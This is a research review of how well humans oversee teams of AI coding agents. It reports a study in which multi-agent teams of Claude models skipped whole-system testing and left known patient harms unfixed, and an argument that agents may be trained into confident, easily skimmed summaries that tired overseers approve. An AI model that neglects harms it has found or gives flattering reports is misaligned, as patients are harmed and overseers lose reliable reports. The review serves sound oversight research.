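In the basic team, a manager agent divided the job among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with the other two models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for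 the others. A company therefore can't predict a team's behavior from how safely one agent behaves, or from the same team's results on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried three kinds of review, and none consistently brought teams back to the single agent's level. Each coder had its own reviewer, coders reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everything. The researchers also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system and to request changes if they found a problem.

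The study attributes much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to do less when others could act instead. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm when they did discover it. Statistically adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the estimated sepsis gap from 24 points to 4, averaged across models. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

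The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, allow it to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for the whole team. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught to 32 percentage points above the basic team's. In the news task, it brought most models close to the single agent's level, but Opus 4.6 remained eight points below it.

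These results are a reason not to replace human checks with a reviewer for each part of the work. They don't show that a human would have done better, because the comparison was with a single agent and no people took part. Also, all the models were Anthropic's, and the tasks forced a choice between safety and cost that most programming jobs don't require.

Still, the same gap in responsibility could arise when a user opens several threads on one project. Each agent is responsible only for its own task, so nobody is responsible for the combined result unless the user takes that on or assigns it to an agent. In the example hour, the user might learn more by testing the assembled program for four minutes than by reading three reports that each describe one part as finished.

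### Whether current agents make people worse at oversight

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies currently design agents degrades human oversight. They start from the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a system does more by itself, its operators get less practice and know less about what is happening, so they are least prepared when the system fails and they have to take over.

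Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse because users must approve actions, judge whether each step is safe and keep track of a long plan while trying to get their own task done. The information they need is spread across logs, tool calls and explanations that appear faster than anyone can read them. Besides the fatigue and loss of skill discussed in the previous section, Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, developers treat those approvals as a sign of quality, and training then produces more such summaries.

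They also respond to three objections:

- **People will adapt.** Users learned how far to trust search engines and may learn the same about agents. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up.
- **Better tools will solve the problem.** Clearer explanations and logs could show users what they need to see. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but say that users rarely read explanations closely and may trust an agent more because of an explanation that is wrong. Better tools also can't relieve someone who has been approving requests all day.
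- **Better-aligned models will need less supervision.** Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on progress nobody has yet demonstrated. Training on human preferences could even make things worse, if people prefer fluent answers that make them less sceptical.

Anthropic's interruption data give the first objection some support. Experienced users interrupt more per turn, whereas they should interrupt less if practice simply made people passive. The recovery in code review that Agarwal and colleagues found also lends it some support. But Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with the quality of people's judgement, which neither measure captures.

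Their own evidence also has gaps. Much of the research they cite on declining skills comes from other kinds of automation or from chatbots, including a study of brain activity during essay writing. That research doesn't track people over months of overseeing agents to see whether they catch fewer errors. The case that agents could weaken their overseers' skills is strong enough to test, but the size of the effect is unknown.

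### Interventions per agent-hour

The approval, interruption, correction and code-review figures above don't separate people who run one agent from people who run several. Srinivasan and colleagues compare one agent with many, but without human supervisors. *ParallelPilot* comes closest to answering the question, but its results on control are developers' impressions, not counts of what they checked.

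The missing study would measure interventions per agent-hour at different levels of concurrency. If people make $I_k$ interventions during the time $T_k$ when exactly $k$ agents are active, the rate is

$$r_k = \frac{I_k}{k\,T_k}$$

The rate is the number of interventions per hour of agent work. Suppose a user intervenes 20 times in ten hours with one agent and 40 times in ten hours with four. The user intervenes twice as often in the second case, but the rate falls from two interventions per agent-hour to one.

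Such a fall would fit the view that parallel use weakens oversight, but it wouldn't prove it, because people may run agents in parallel only when the tasks are easy and need less correction. An experiment could address this by randomly assigning people to supervise one, two, four or eight agents on similar tasks. It would also need to count corrections made after an agent stops, since the SWE-chat data suggest that these are about ten times as common as interruptions.

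In a count of interventions, a user who checked and found nothing wrong also looks the same as one who never checked. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' output and recording how many the overseer catches. Suppose people with eight agents intervened half as often per agent-hour as people with one. If they still caught as many planted errors, they would be choosing well what to check, but if they caught far fewer, parallel use would have weakened oversight, even if they felt in control.

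OpenAI and Anthropic could make a first estimate without an experiment. OpenAI already measures concurrency and interventions for its researchers, and would only need to report how one varies with the other. Anthropic can link requests within Claude Code and already counts interruptions. Outside researchers could try the same with the SWE-chat logs, but developers who publish sessions from one project may also be running agents on private ones, so some work that looks like one person with one agent could be parallel.
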